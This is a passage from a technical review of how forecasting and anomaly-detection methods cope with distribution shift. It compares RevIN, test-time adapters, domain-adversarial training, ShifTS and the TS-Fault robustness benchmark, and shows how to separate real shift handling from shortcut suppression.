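The cause of a change in level also matters. When electricity use really rises, future values are higher too, and RevIN correctly raises the forecast. When only the sensor develops an offset, RevIN carries that offset into the forecast, which helps predict the faulty sensor's next reading but makes predictions of the true value worse.

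### Failed repairs on weekend traffic

Bishi and colleagues tried several repairs for the weekend failure on the LargeST-SD traffic data. One was test-time adaptation, which updates a model during use with unlabelled test data. They added an adapter called TTRA, a small set of adjustable weights, to Chronos-2 and left the original weights unchanged. They learned the adapter's starting weights from weekday data and gave it one training step for each window, using only past readings.

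TTRA reduced the pinball loss, which measures errors in quantile forecasts, by 13.1 per cent on weekday validation data. On weekends, it raised that loss by 8.3 per cent and the mean absolute error from 26.14 to 27.80 vehicles per 15 minutes. Before training any adapter, Bishi and colleagues had registered a prediction that TTRA would reduce the weekend degradation by at least 10 per cent. Instead, it raised the error at every forecast distance.

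They also gave Graph WaveNet, which they had trained only on weekdays, the same kind of per-window normalisation as the foundation models. The table includes this test and one in which Chronos-2 received only the last 24 hours of readings instead of 128.

| Forecaster | Change in error from weekdays to weekends | Weekend error |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | +29% | 26.14 |
| Chronos-2, 24 hours of readings | Below −25% | 29.76 |
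| Graph WaveNet, trained on weekdays | +43% | 24.67 |
| The same network with per-window normalisation | +26% | 27.85 |

Normalisation narrowed the gap between Graph WaveNet's weekday and weekend errors from 43 to 26 per cent, but the weekend error was higher. The percentages come from a single training run, while the errors are averages over three. If the percentages also held for the averages, the gap narrowed because the weekday error rose from about 17 to about 22, more than the weekend error did. Three runs are too few to be sure that normalisation raised the weekend error, but it clearly did not bring that error near the 15.60 that the network reached when trained on weekends.

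The shorter history had an even more misleading effect. It more than doubled Chronos-2's weekday error, to over 40, making it higher than the weekend error. Judged by the gap alone, the shorter history would seem to have fixed the problem completely, although it made the model worse on both weekdays and weekends.

Bishi and colleagues got better results with a simple rule that selects a forecaster according to whether the date falls on a weekend. They used validation data to choose Chronos-2 for weekdays and the historical average for weekends. This reduced the weekend error to 21.57, but it required labelled validation data from weekends. Graph WaveNet trained on ordinary data still did better than this rule.

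### Making training and test features look alike

Domain-adversarial training tries to remove shift from a model's internal features, using labelled training data and unlabelled test data. One part of the network learns to predict the answer from the features, while a domain classifier learns to distinguish training features from test features. The features are adjusted to improve the prediction and make the domain classifier less accurate. If training succeeds, the features are useful for the task and look alike in the training and test periods.

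Cai and colleagues examined one such method, DANN, on classifying land use in satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards. They applied the decomposition described earlier to each network's own features to split up the drop in accuracy.

| Part of the accuracy loss, points | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar features | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| Conditional shift given the features | −0.04 | 5.29 |
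| New features | 4.62 | 1.49 |
| Total | 7.40 | 7.03 |

DANN reduced the two feature terms from 7.44 points to 1.74, as it was designed to. But the conditional term rose by 5.33 points, and DANN was no more accurate on the test images than ordinary training. The relation between images and land use was the same for both networks, so the larger conditional term must come from the features DANN learned.

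Matching the features can do harm when faults become more or less common. Suppose 10 per cent of the press's parts are faulty in spring and 50 per cent in autumn. A perfect detector would flag five times the share of parts in autumn, so the domain classifier could use its output to tell the seasons apart. If the features must look identical in both seasons, the detector has to flag the same share of parts in each. A detector that is always right in spring would then flag 10 per cent of the autumn parts and miss at least 40 faulty parts in every 100 made.

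Cai and colleagues tested only one method on one dataset of satellite images, so their experiment doesn't show that domain-adversarial training fails on sensor data. An engineer who uses this training on a press should still check whether the conditional term grows as the feature terms shrink.

### Comparisons with plain training

Two benchmarks from 2022 tried to standardize such comparisons for time series. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) collected ten datasets, including brain recordings and signals from smart devices, and found large room for improvement in both plain training and algorithms designed to withstand shift. *ADATIME* (2022) compared methods that adapt to unlabelled test data, using the same underlying networks and realistic ways of choosing settings. How settings are chosen matters because a method that needs no test labels gains an unfair advantage if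 researchers use those labels to tune it.

More recent results make a stronger case for methods designed to handle shift. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (Zhao, Liu and Prakash, 2025) introduced ShifTS, which combines RevIN with a method for handling conditional shift. ShifTS identifies patterns in accompanying series that are stably related to the target, learns to forecast them, and uses those forecasts to help predict the target. In the main results, it lowered the average error of all three forecasters on all six datasets. For Crossformer, a transformer that does not normalise each window, the error on influenza data fell by 82 per cent.

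The comparison with RevIN alone shows where most of that gain comes from.

| Mean squared error of Crossformer | Plain training | RevIN alone | ShifTS | Share of the gain that RevIN achieves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 3.705 | 0.815 | 0.668 | 95% |
| Exchange rates | 0.819 | 0.475 | 0.470 | 99% |
| ETTh1 | 0.254 | 0.085 | 0.076 | 95% |
| ETTh2 | 0.937 | 0.205 | 0.194 | 99% |

The remaining improvement can still be useful. On influenza, ShifTS has an error 18 per cent lower than RevIN alone. The iTransformer results are better evidence for the new part of ShifTS, because iTransformer already normalises its windows. ShifTS cut iTransformer's error by 14 per cent on influenza, 15 per cent on exchange rates and about 5 per cent on the four electricity transformer datasets.

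Four general methods for conditional shift did less well without normalisation. On exchange rates, their errors ranged from 0.821 to 0.846, slightly higher than with plain training.

Zhao, Liu and Prakash left out traffic and weather data because these series shift little. Testing on such data would have shown whether ShifTS worsens forecasts when there is little shift to correct, as RevIN did on Traffic. The main comparisons also lack a baseline that repeats the last value, which is hard to beat on financial prices.

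### Adapting an anomaly detector

CANDI, the test-time adaptation method discussed earlier with the SWaT water plant, gives some of the best results for anomaly detection. It keeps the original detector fixed and trains small modules before and after it. It trains them on windows that are probably false alarms, which score above the alarm threshold but have internal features similar to those of normal validation windows that also scored high. It also includes some windows with moderate scores.

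On one server, CANDI raised the probability that a random anomaly ranked above a random normal moment from 0.451, which is worse than guessing, to 0.717. An earlier adaptation method, M2N2, reached at most 0.640. On SWaT, however, the two methods did about equally well, with 0.891 for M2N2 and 0.889 for CANDI. The better ranking on the server also didn't always produce useful alarms, since F1 stayed at 0.017 at the strictest threshold.

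Adapting to unlabelled data can train a detector to treat anomalies as normal. Kim and colleagues counted the anomalies among the windows CANDI used for adaptation. On another server, SMD_1-8, they found 675, or 72 per cent of the anomalies in the test data. These made up only 3.5 per cent of the adaptation windows, and the ranking probability still rose from 0.719 to 0.867. A long attack on a plant could make up a much larger share of the windows.

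The choice of windows also has to be combined with the fixed detector. When Kim and colleagues selected windows the same way but updated the whole detector, its ranking probability on SWaT fell to 0.80, below the 0.83 it had without adaptation.

### When a robustness score rewards a worse model

*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 forecasters on clean inputs and on copies with added faults. The milder faults distorted a short event or the relations between channels. The severe ones changed the trend and rhythm while deleting readings, or spread a sensor fault to other channels. Forecasts were always scored against clean values. The milder faults raised the typical error by at most 18 per cent for every model, while the severe ones often raised it more than tenfold.

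| Forecaster | Clean error | Error with faults | Robustness rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 2 |
| GRU | 0.680 | 0.775 | 3 |
| Repeating the last value | 1.238 | 129.5 | 4 |
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.59 | 7 |
| PatchTST | 0.551 | 86.63 | 14 |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 18 |

Faults barely affected the two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. The three foundation models, including TimesFM, had the highest errors when faults were present. Zhao, Xu and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.544 between accuracy on clean data and robustness, and conclude that choosing a forecaster by its error on clean data favours fragile models.

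That correlation depends on how they measure robustness. They rank models by the median percentage rise in error, which penalises models with low clean error. Repeating the last value ranks above N-BEATS, although N-BEATS has a lower average error both with and without faults. If the 21 models are ranked by their average error with faults instead, the correlation with clean error is only about +0.05. The team preferred medians because averages give the most extreme faults a lot of weight. Clean accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which model will withstand severe faults, but the evidence that accurate models are generally worse is much weaker.

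The benchmark needs another simple baseline, a forecaster that always predicts the training average. It would have a perfect robustness score because no fault in the input could change its output. Comparing the LSTM with this forecaster would help show how much of the LSTM's stability comes from making little use of its input.

Finally, resisting a faulty input is different from adapting to a real change. In the benchmark's regime fault, the input shows a new trend but the future continues the old one, so a forecaster that correctly follows real changes would do badly on this test. An engineer who expects broken sensors should give these results more weight than one who expects the process itself to change.

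### How a shortcut can hide in these comparisons

A method can also reduce test error by suppressing a shortcut and be wrongly credited with handling shift. Suppose average force depends on the speed of the press, and most of the faulty runs in spring were slow. The detector can then use the level of the force curve as a sign of speed, and therefore of faults. In summer, the plant replaces a sensor, which adds an offset, and in autumn speed is no longer correlated with faults. Instance normalisation removes both the offset and the level that the detector used as a cue.

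These invented figures show how to tell the two effects apart:

| Accuracy in autumn | Trained with the speed cue | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain detector | 76% | 85% |
| With normalisation | 86% | 86% |

Normalisation gains 10 points when the cue is in the training data and 1 point when it is not. About 9 of the 10 points therefore come from suppressing the shortcut, and the remaining point comes from handling the offset and other changes. If normalisation had gained 10 points in both columns, the cue would not explain the improvement.

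The same question arises with ShifTS. It favours patterns that are stably related to the target and drops those that are related only occasionally, which could include shortcut cues. Zhao, Liu and Prakash found that ShifTS helped more where the future values of the accompanying series carried more information about the target (p = 0.012). This suggests that ShifTS may instead help by making better use of legitimate evidence that plain training leaves unused. In that case, it should also help on a held-out set from the same period as the training data.

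Domain-adversarial training can make a model rely more on a shortcut, because it suppresses features that distinguish the domains. If half the press runs are slow in both seasons, speed alone doesn't distinguish the seasons, so the training doesn't remove it. If a new sensor also changes the force curve, the training pushes the model to suppress the real evidence in that curve while keeping the speed shortcut, and unlabelled autumn data can't reveal the mistake.

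### Separating shift from shortcut

When the engineer can't retrain the model without the cue, comparing accuracy on different test sets can help. The table shows how accuracy should change on each set after adding a method that has only one of the two effects.

| Test set | Method only handles shift | Method only suppresses the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Spring held-out windows | Little change | Little change or a loss |
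| Spring windows with the cue swapped at random | Little change | Gain |
| Autumn windows, weighted so that the cue predicts faults as well as in spring | Gain | Little change or a loss |
| All autumn windows | Gain | Gain if the cue now misleads |

The weighted autumn set needs labels and some windows in which the cue still agrees with the answer. If there are only a few such windows, the result will depend heavily on each one. For the swapped spring windows, the engineer should also run the placebo edits described earlier, to check whether the method merely handles altered inputs better.

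A gain on every test set, including the ordinary spring windows, points to a better forecaster or detector in general. A method should first lower the error in the new conditions, and only then does the held-out result help to explain why. Subtracting the gain on the held-out set from the gain in the test measures only how much the gap between the two errors narrowed, not robustness. For the normalised Graph WaveNet, the difference would be about +1.7 vehicles, even though the error rose by about 5 vehicles on weekdays and 3 on weekends.

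The plain model should also have access to the same data as the new method. If the method uses unlabelled autumn data, the engineer can recalculate the plain model's scaling from those data. If the method needs labelled autumn windows to choose its settings, the engineer should be able to use them to train the plain model or adjust its alarm threshold. With a few simple choices of this kind, the plain model would have beaten the adapter on weekend traffic.
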